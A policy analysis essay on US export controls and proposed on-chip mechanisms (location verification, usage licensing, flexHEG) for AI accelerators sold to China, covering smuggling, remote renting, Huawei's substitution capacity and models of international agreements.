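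US chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers under this and similar permissions, according to congressional records described in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The total includes H200s and MI325Xs, and would equal 880,000 H100e if all were H200s or about 1.16 million if all were MI325Xs. Any weaker chips would lower the figure. The number delivered may be much smaller than the number approved, but if all were delivered, licensed imports would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026, and the 40 and 35 in the example would be about the right proportions.

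The example is much less realistic about the mechanisms. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation, and Nvidia's tool does not cover AMD's chips. A firmware update of the kind Petrie describes might add licensing to some of these chips, but their Chinese owners would have to install it. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would not change this, since it does not direct Commerce to require chips that can be shut down. Washington has therefore approved the sale of a very large amount of computing power that it cannot withdraw through on-chip mechanisms, and usage licensing cannot currently be applied to any of the example's 35 imported units.

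### Smuggled chips

The best evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases. The Korea Times reports that in 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring whose members allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with those of a fake company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people affiliated with a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that C4ADS studied. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought had never entered Singapore and had gone through it to other countries. He also said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, though it does not want companies to use it to get around them.

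On-chip mechanisms would help detect these tricks. A new label can deceive a customs officer, but Nvidia could still identify the chip by the key inside it. A location check would also show that chips booked to Singapore were not there.

Investigators describe these cases in dollars more often than in chips, which makes the total hard to estimate. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed. At an assumed $40,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, that would buy 115,000 GPUs, equivalent to 115,000 H100s if all were H100s or about 260,000 if all were B200s. It is unclear how many, if any, reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even if all the GPUs did reach China, they would amount to 13% to 30% of Huawei's output for 2026. Other smuggling would add to this, and case files do not include smuggling that nobody has detected.

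### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Neither figure can be converted into H100e, because data centres also hold ordinary servers. Still, in China's case, renting may well exceed the 10 units in the example.

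US policy on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips abroad was confused for several years. According to the National Law Review's commentary, an October 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether this covered renting. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for licensing chips worldwide. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that Chinese-headquartered firms needed a licence for advanced chips even at their foreign sites. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

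Commerce then dealt with renting directly in a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media use.

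"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is 758 H100s or 334 B200s according to The National Law Review's commentary. That is less than 1% of the 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues considered typical for training a frontier system, so the threshold is strict. It applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. An operator could therefore probably serve a Chinese customer from several small, unconnected sites, but the customer would have to link them to use them together for one large training run.

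The rule depends on what sellers know about their customers. A company selling chips to a foreign data centre must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, Commerce presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when someone rents the computing power to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. This is meant to stop a Chinese firm from hiring a foreign company to do the training.

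The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This part of the rule addresses smuggling more than renting, and location verification would support it directly. If Commerce licensed 5,000 chips for a site in Malaysia, regular signed replies from the chips would be evidence that they were still there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Auditors could compare those disclosures with the chips'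 replies.

The rule leaves several routes open. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Patel said in 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google, so American clouds are a realistic alternative. A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for a company that already has enough chips than for one that needs more.

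The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Commerce had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. It now says that much of this renting had been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

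Usage licensing would let a licensing authority set conditions even for a data centre that has all the chips it needs. The authority could renew a licence only if the operator proved that it had checked its customers, and the chips of an operator that refused would slow down or stop.

### Controls on the outsider's own chips

None of these tools affects the 40 units that come from the country's own chips. The United States can reduce those in other ways, which do not depend on anything inside the chip.

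One option is to threaten the users of outsiders' chips. In May 2025 Commerce issued guidance that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" US export rules, and that companies should first confirm that the supplier had all the necessary authorisations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises it. The guidance relies on US export rules that cover some goods made abroad with American technology or tools. It could deter a bank in Singapore or a cloud provider in the Gulf, because neither would want to lose access to American suppliers. It is unlikely to deter a company inside China that American suppliers already cannot serve, and nearly all Ascends are in China. The guidance may therefore keep outsiders' chips from spreading to other countries, but it will not take much computing power away from China.

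Another approach is to stop foreign factories from making the chips, since Huawei's Ascends have relied on dies from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for checking what foundries and packaging companies make and for whom. Foundries make chips that other firms design. Both kinds of company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. The rule also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under it, and predicts immediate disruption for any that Commerce has not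 already approved.

Controls on equipment and memory reduce what the country can make at home. The United States began restricting exports of certain chip technology to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more types of chipmaking machine, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). This alignment matters because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In December 2024 the United States added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and further rules on foreign-made products.

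Of these controls, those on memory currently seem to affect Huawei most. In Epoch AI's admittedly implausible scenario of a tenfold rise in smuggled HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about eleven times what Chinese memory alone allows. A perfect on-chip mechanism on every Nvidia chip would not change that output. But the equipment and memory controls depend on a few foreign suppliers, so they weaken as China develops its own.

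### How much does the margin matter?

Mechanisms on coalition chips will probably still constrain China for the next few years, even though it makes its own chips, because its factories are already short of memory and cannot quickly replace the chips that the coalition withholds. Suppose China has 100 units, 15 of them smuggled. If location checks exposed the smuggling route and the authorities closed it, Huawei could not make 15 more, so China would have 85 units until domestic production caught up.

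The loss may also be larger than calculated. Replacing one smuggled B200 would take nearly four average Ascends, which would need more power and more connections between chips to do the same work.

Whether losing 15 or even 60 units matters depends on what the coalition wants to prevent. If it wants to stop China from training any frontier-scale model, on-chip mechanisms are too weak. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is nearly nine times the 100,000 H100s typical for one frontier system in 2025. These chips go to many buyers, but the government could gather enough of them in one place if it wanted to. If the coalition wants to limit how many such models China trains, how many experiments its researchers run, or how many users or military systems the models can serve, then every unit matters because each adds to China's total computing power.

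The constraint becomes weaker as the country's own production grows relative to what it gets from the coalition. Call the computing power from its own chips *D* and the computing power from coalition chips *F*. If the coalition withdrew every licence, the country would lose the share

*r* = *F* / (*D* + *F*).

In the example *r* is 60%. If *D* grows by a factor *d* each year and *F* by a factor *f*, then after *t* years

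*r* = 1 / (1 + (*D*/*F*)(*d*/*f*)ᵗ).

Only the ratio *d*/*f* matters. The table starts from the example's 40 and 60 units, and the growth rates are illustrative.

| How fast own supply grows relative to coalition supply (*d*/*f*) | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast (0.5) | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Equally fast (1) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 60% | 40% | 23% |
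| Twice as fast (2) | 60% | 27% | 9% |

Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei imply that *d* is about 1.07 up to 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, and roughly 2 up to 2030 in the optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. If coalition supply stayed the same, the optimistic scenario would correspond to the bottom row, and withdrawing every licence in 2030 would remove less than a tenth of China's computing power. In the pessimistic scenario, the share lost would still be above half in 2028. This calculation uses yearly output as a stand-in for the whole stock of chips, which changes more slowly.

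The value of *f*, by contrast, depends largely on the coalition. Selling more chips preserves its leverage by giving it more to withdraw, but China then has more computing power for as long as the licences remain valid. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest, argues for selling. He says that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", and that sales to China will keep it dependent on American technology. His argument depends on whether Chinese buyers who can get American chips buy fewer Chinese ones, and whether they would still choose American chips that Washington could switch off.

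## Does requiring the mechanisms push buyers to chips without them?

Huang's argument is about buyers in China, but opponents of the Chip Security Act make a similar one about buyers everywhere. They say foreign customers will value a chip less if it reports on its owner, and will switch to a supplier that doesn't require reporting. There is little evidence of this outside China so far, mainly because Huawei has almost nothing to sell there. Inside China, the government already wanted firms to buy domestic chips, whether or not foreign ones carried a mechanism.

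### The argument and the reply

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, set out the opponents' case against the bill's original text. It argues that a location mechanism gives attackers a new way into the chip, and that the extra parts and processing slow the chip slightly. Foreign customers also worry about privacy and control over their data. These drawbacks make American chips less attractive, and some countries may turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The group expects American makers to lose market share over time but doesn't estimate how much.

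Nvidia's objection is mostly about trust. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia sees worries about backdoors and tracking as the same problem, since both could make overseas customers distrust it and reduce its market share. Nvidia has objected less firmly on engineering grounds. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

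If customers did leave, the chips they bought instead would carry no mechanism, and their money would help Huawei expand.

Supporters answer that the checks place very little burden on honest buyers. CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that timed signals would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. The software could not monitor what the chip was computing or slow it down. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Most data centres are large buildings with publicly known addresses, so a commercial operator would reveal almost nothing.

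The group also overstates the Act by saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the text only declines to require them. Buyers also have reason to consider what later laws might require. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. The Senate's original version of the Act already required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

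Licensing would cost a buyer much more than a location check. Suppose a company plans to use a chip for four years and must renew its licence three times. If it expects a 5% chance of refusal each time, it can expect to get about 3.7 years of use and lose 7% of the chip's value. At a 20% chance, it can expect to get about three years and lose 26%. A Swiss bank would put the chance near zero, but a Chinese-owned cloud company in Malaysia might not. Licensing therefore gives the most reason to avoid licensed chips to the customers the coalition most wants to keep on them.

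Supporters also reply that tracking would increase sales. They argue that the US government can now either block shipments to countries where smuggling is common, which encourages those countries to invest in Chinese technology, or allow them freely and let smugglers profit. If officials could see where chips were, they could approve more exports to trusted buyers.

Foreign buyers could plausibly get easier access to chips in return for accepting tracking, but current policy doesn't yet guarantee it. The November 2026 rule can exempt companies with American headquarters from its licence requirement for Malaysia and other high-risk countries. A Malaysian company can't get that exemption by using chips that report their location.

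### China's response

The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. The regulator was concerned about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that, according to software experts, a maker can verify location without weakening a chip's security.

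The H20 had no location mechanism of the kind the bill proposed, and Congress had not passed the bill. Nvidia therefore suffered some of the harm of tracking even though it had left the mechanism out of the chips it sold to China.

Chinese authorities then restricted purchases. In August 2025 they reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. President Trump decided in December to allow sales of the stronger H200, but TRT World reported that analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy it. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped H200s at the border, before officials approved a first batch for a few large technology companies.

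It is hard to know how much of this was about security. Chinese buyers probably would not come back if the mechanism disappeared, because their government had begun to limit purchases of chips that had no mechanism. The United States has also been cutting off foreign chips since 2022, which gives Beijing a reason to favour domestic ones that has nothing to do with tracking. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls brought into line Chinese companies and officials who had not previously been committed to replacing American technology. A location requirement gives Beijing another public argument for a policy it already had.

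Chinese companies often want something different from their government. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that China, "along with every other global power", wants the most sophisticated AI chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He also said he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. That is nearly a third of the number of Ascend chips that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei for the same year. People who break the law to get Nvidia chips, when they could wait for Ascends, evidently have a strong preference for Nvidia.

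However, smuggling does not show that these buyers would accept tracking, since tracking is meant to catch smugglers. If it drives them to other chips in the next few years, they will probably turn to older, second-hand American chips without a mechanism, such as Nvidia's H100, before they turn to Huawei.

### Can Huawei take the orders?

Buyers outside China are a better test of the substitution argument, because their governments mostly have no chip industry to protect. Documented sales of Huawei's Ascend chips to them are tiny, consistent with the small test quantities that the company admits to. The best-known larger plan was Malaysia's. A deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascends by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Even if the plan had gone ahead with Huawei's better chips, it would have supplied about 2,300 H100e, roughly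 one day of Huawei's estimated 2026 production.

The retreat came only days after Washington issued its warning about using Ascends, and may have had more to do with the warning than with Huawei's chips. We therefore can't tell from this episode what Malaysian buyers wanted.

Huawei could not meet a large foreign order. If the buyers of 1% of the computing power that the world will add in 2026 switched to Huawei, they would need about 360,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly two-fifths of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

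For now, therefore, a foreign buyer who switches to Huawei hardly changes the share of chips that have the mechanisms. Memory limits how many Ascends Huawei can make, so each one sold to a buyer in Jakarta is one that a buyer in Shenzhen doesn't get. Nvidia's chips are also scarce, so it can sell the unwanted GPU to someone else, and only the chips' locations change. Extra foreign orders would matter if they let Huawei make more chips, but Huawei already lacks the memory to fill its orders at home.

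The argument gets stronger if memory stops limiting Huawei's chip production. Foreign sales would then pay for expansion, and later sales would be easier once foreign developers had learned to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Transformer raises the possibility that insisting on oversight could make Huawei the more viable option for foreign governments, but notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale.

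Nvidia's requirement that some non-US cloud providers install Fleet Intelligence will produce some direct evidence of whether buyers switch. The company will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia would be unlikely to volunteer for this if it expected tracking to drive these customers away, although it was under pressure from Congress when it announced the requirement. If providers leave over the checks, orders for Ascend chips in Southeast Asia should rise after the requirement takes effect. If they install the software and stay, the substitution argument will have failed for a group of buyers who are supposed to have a choice.

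### When strict controls speed up the rival

Restrictions may affect whole industries as well as individual buyers, by encouraging a rival country to build its own chips sooner. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the drawbacks of export controls, which strengthen the economic incentives for domestic producers.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of the problem by Yoon, Oh and colleagues, *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026). As Ansari describes it, one state decides how strictly to control exports, firms bear the cost of complying, and a rival nation can respond by evading the controls or by innovating. In the model, very strict controls can speed up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls combine targeted enforcement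 with compliance costs that firms can manage.

How soon a backfire would matter can be seen with a simpler calculation, which is separate from that model. As before, *D* is a country's computing power from its own chips and *F* its computing power from the coalition's. If the coalition keeps selling, suppose both grow by a factor *a* each year. If it bans sales, *F* falls to zero but the country's own production grows by a larger factor *b*, because its chipmakers now have the whole home market. The ban leaves the country with more computing power than it would otherwise have had once

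*D b*ᵗ > (*D* + *F*) *a*ᵗ,

which happens after

*t* = ln((*D* + *F*)/*D*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years.

With the earlier example of 40 units from the country's own chips and 60 from the coalition's, the results are:

| How much faster own production grows under a ban (*b*/*a*) | Years until the ban backfires |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9.6 |
| 1.2 times | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 |

The calculation treats yearly supply as if it were the whole stock, and assumes that the ban also stops smuggling and renting. It shows that strict controls can speed up the rival without failing, because a ban can accelerate Chinese production from its first day and still leave China with less computing power for years.

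The crucial number is *b*/*a*, and nobody has measured it for AI chips. The closest evidence is about innovation. Liu, Liu and colleagues, economists at Fudan, MIT and Harvard, found that US export controls raised Chinese firms' research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products. A response this large makes a ratio of exactly 1 hard to believe. But much work remains between a patent and a working memory stack. If foreign machines and Chinese memory limit how many Ascends Huawei can make, extra research money will raise output only slowly, and the ratio may stay close to 1 for several years.

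Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, describes another way a sanction can backfire. When a government uses a choke point in the supply chain to hold back a rival, less productive firms find it worthwhile to enter the market. Unless nearly all the existing and new firms cooperate with the sanction, it fails and benefits foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones. By the same logic, requiring on-chip mechanisms only from American designers could attract new suppliers from friendly countries too, unless those countries adopted the same rule.

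Location checks should push far fewer buyers to other chips than a ban would, because customers can still legally buy the coalition's chips and mainly lose the option to resell them quietly to someone in China. The opponents' economic evidence is mostly about harsher measures. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants such controls kept to a minimum, models a complete break with China and estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Only about $9 billion of that would go to firms in mainland China. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms between $12 billion and $15 billion each.

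Those figures cover all semiconductors. They are somewhat reassuring, since most of the lost sales would go to American allies. But the pattern may not hold for AI accelerators, where Huawei is a more serious alternative to Nvidia than any Korean or European firm.

A milder version of the claim is that lost revenue would weaken American firms. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, found that American suppliers affected by export controls lost revenue, profitability, bank credit and staff. Their capital spending stayed stable, which suggests that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment. That weakens the prediction that restrictions will make the coalition lose its technical lead, although capital spending is not the same as research spending.

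### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried before to put a mechanism for government access into a commercial chip. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data while letting the authorities decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the call.

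Like on-chip governance, the Clipper chip worked only in devices whose makers installed it, and hardly any did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a design flaw let users shut the government out. The Center's account is misleading on this point, because it says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The receiving chip used a 16-bit code to check the field that gave the government access, so a user who tried about 65,000 random fields could expect to find a false one that passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the government could not read it. This is much closer to the problem facing on-chip mechanisms than unauthorised access is, because the person holding the chip has a reason to defeat the mechanism.

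Buyers who wanted encryption without the mechanism had plenty of alternatives. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The US government was still restricting exports of strong American encryption, so foreign suppliers served the customers who could not buy it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that these controls failed and were largely dismantled by 2000 because software can be copied at almost no cost.

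Opponents of the Chip Security Act often cite Clipper. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison because a location check needs only a software update, it cannot read the user's data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper used a secret algorithm. These are good reasons to expect less public anger, but they don't address whether buyers could find an alternative, which determines the scheme's coverage.

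The stronger reason is that chips can't be copied the way software can. After a programmer in Finland wrote a good encryption program, a million people could use it the next day. A company that wants to replace 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s with Huawei's Ascend 910Cs needs about 3,000 of them to match the B200s' arithmetic throughput, and someone must make every die and memory stack. Foreign encryption was also often as good as American encryption, while Ascend chips are well behind Nvidia's current ones.

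This difference depends on China's production staying small. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei alone makes a third to a half as much in 2030 as the world adds in 2026. A foreign buyer who disliked tracking could then buy from Huawei at a reasonable price, much as a buyer in 1999 could choose from those 805 encryption products.

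## Would outside producers install the mechanisms themselves?

If Huawei and the other Chinese designers fitted mechanisms to their own chips, it would matter much less who bought the chips. These companies already build several of the necessary parts because their customers want them. But they have little reason to let a foreign government use those parts, and nobody has yet built a mechanism that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

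### Customers who want secure chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect US export controls and demand for security to bring on-chip mechanisms into ordinary products. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, for example, does not want a data-centre technician to copy it. Demand for security has already produced confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted outside a protected area and proves to the user that it is doing so.

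Huawei's customers push it towards such features, although export controls don't. Huawei lists secure boot, which lets a chip start only with firmware that Huawei has signed, among the functions of its Ascend products. *Ascend-CC* (2024), by Aritra Dhar and colleagues, mostly at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, describes a confidential computing design for Ascend chips. The design hides the model and the user's data from the host computer, and the chip attests to the task it is running. This is a research design, and the paper doesn't show that Huawei sells it. Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, sells central processors that encrypt the memory of each virtual machine.

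Chinese standards encourage the same kind of protection. Under China's baseline network security standard, in force since December 2019, operators may use a hardware root of trust (a component whose keys and code an attacker can't easily change) to check startup code and system programs. From the second protection level up, a failed check should trigger an alarm and be recorded at the operator's own security management centre. The standard has no provision for chips to report their location or answer to an outside authority.

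| Function | Whom it serves | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Maker and owner, against altered firmware | Usually only the operator |
| Confidential computing | User, against the machine's operator | The user |
| Attestation | Anyone who needs proof of the chip's state | Whoever the owner allows to ask |
| Location verification | Seller or regulator | Seller or regulator |
| Usage licensing | Licensing authority | Licensing authority |

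Customers will pay for secure boot and confidential computing because these functions protect their own work. Few would pay for location verification or licensing, which let someone else monitor or restrict them. Attestation could serve either purpose. A bank could use a signature from a Huawei Ascend chip to confirm that its data is safe, and the same signature would help an inspector if Huawei supplied what was needed to check it. Customer demand can therefore lead producers to build the technical foundation, but an outside government would still need permission to use it.

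Makers may also want to monitor their chips for their own reasons. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could use such mechanisms to stop customers from using gaming chips in data centres. Huawei has less reason to police which customers use which product, because it cannot meet demand at home.

### A government that wants to control its exports

Beijing could require mechanisms on chips that leave China, much as Congress may soon do for American ones. China has already tried to control sensitive goods after their first sale. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended the rule a month later during a trade truce with Washington.

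Very few Ascend chips go abroad, so there is little to control there so far. In China, the government could use licensing to decide which companies may run large clusters. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they operate, and warn that a government could abuse this power over individual users. Beijing can already give orders to Chinese data centres by other means, so it may see little need for on-chip licensing.

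If China did build such mechanisms into its chips, Beijing would control the mechanisms. The coalition would gain nothing unless Beijing shared the results, and it would have to trust that they were accurate. A buyer in Malaysia might also worry that Beijing could switch off its chips.

### Trading mechanisms for memory

The prospect of looser export controls gives Nvidia a reason to accept mechanisms. A similar incentive for Huawei would be access to products it cannot legally buy, especially high-bandwidth memory. The coalition could offer to supply this memory if Huawei put an agreed mechanism on every Ascend chip.

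This would be a valuable offer. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2028, ten times as much smuggled memory would raise Huawei's output from about 1 million H100e to 11 million. Suppose, as an illustration, that the coalition supplied that extra memory legally. Huawei would then make 11 million H100e with mechanisms instead of 1 million without them. If *p* is the chance that China defeats the mechanism on all 11 million, the expected amount outside the coalition's control is 11*p* million, which is less than the 1 million without the deal only if *p* is below about 9%.

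The coalition would therefore need great confidence in the mechanism, even if it did not mind China having eleven times as much monitored computing power. It could reduce the risk by delivering memory in instalments and stopping at the first sign of cheating. This works for memory because Huawei uses up each stack in making a chip, but it works less well for lithography machines, which could keep producing chips for years after a deal collapsed.

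China would also take a risk, because Washington could stop deliveries once Huawei had designed its products around foreign memory. US export controls since 2022 have given Chinese firms good reason to expect that. The offer will also lose value as China's own memory improves. There is no public sign that any government has made such an offer.

### A mutual agreement

China might accept mechanisms on its chips if the United States accepted them on its own. In Aarne and Petrie's model of such an agreement, each side chooses whether to cooperate or race. The side that breaks the agreement first improves its chance of winning the race but raises both sides' risk of a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI systems.

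A simplified version shows how the model works. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, the value of winning the race *W*, and the value of losing or of a catastrophe 0. A state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *q*, provided that no catastrophe happens, and the chance of a catastrophe is *c*. Breaking the agreement pays only if

(1 − *c*) × *q* × *W* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *q* = 75%, this holds only when *c* is below about 11%. Aarne and Petrie calculate a threshold of roughly 10% for the same values. The result depends heavily on *W*. A government that values winning at twice the status quo does better by breaking the agreement unless it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above a third. At three times the status quo, that threshold rises to 56%. In the model, then, an agreement could hold between governments that fear catastrophe and don't expect much from dominance,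 but the model is not evidence that Washington and Beijing are such governments.

In the model, the side that is behind also seems to have more reason to sign. If China thought it had only a 40% chance of winning after breaking the agreement first, it would have to value winning at more than 2.5 times the status quo for cheating to be worthwhile, even with no risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to seek guarantees that preserve the balance of power, and leading states to resist giving up their advantage. On this reasoning, the United States might be harder to persuade than China.

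American policy currently offers China nothing in return, since the June draft of the Chip Security Act does not cover chips inside the United States. A mutual agreement would have to let Chinese inspectors verify claims about American data centres.

### Why neither side would trust the other's design

Beijing has already questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip that had no tracking mechanism, and it would be far more suspicious of one that did. Aarne and Petrie point to earlier speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Such suspicion can last for years. The NSA altered DES in the 1970s, and outside researchers did not discover until around 1990 that the changes had strengthened it against a type of attack they had not known about.

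A mechanism from Huawei would solve Beijing's problem, but the coalition would have trouble trusting it. Huawei would generate the keys and could keep copies, so a valid signature would not prove that a reply came from the chip named in it. Huawei would also sign the firmware, so it could approve a version that gave false answers. Even if Huawei were honest, the Chinese government might compel it to cooperate.

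A government with influence over a chip designer or factory could also build a weakness into an entire production run, whereas someone who steals chips has to defeat the protections on each one separately. Every chip in the run would share the flaw and pass the same tests. The United States would worry about this in Chinese factories, and China would worry about it in the factories that serve Nvidia.

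Aarne and Petrie suggest international oversight of production, with inspectors from each bloc on site and random tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory alters *n* devices and inspectors test a random fraction *p*, the chance that their sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one device in a thousand is sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is about 10% when there are 100 altered devices, 63% when there are 1,000 and over 99% when there are 5,000. Training a frontier model on altered chips takes tens of thousands of them, so the sample would almost certainly include some. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, and sampling would probably miss it.

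Sampling also helps only if inspectors can recognise an altered chip. They can compare a chip with the agreed design, but if the design itself contains the weakness, every chip will match. The two sides therefore have to trust the design before they can usefully inspect the factory.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most developed proposal for a mechanism that rival states could share is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG. It began as an idea of David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. The basic design works like this:

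1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can observe and encrypt the data going in and out.
3. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it.
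4. The devices combine these receipts into a summary, such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train", without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model.
5. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that disable the AI chip for good.

The receipts have to show where each piece of work came from, or the same work could be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own count, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

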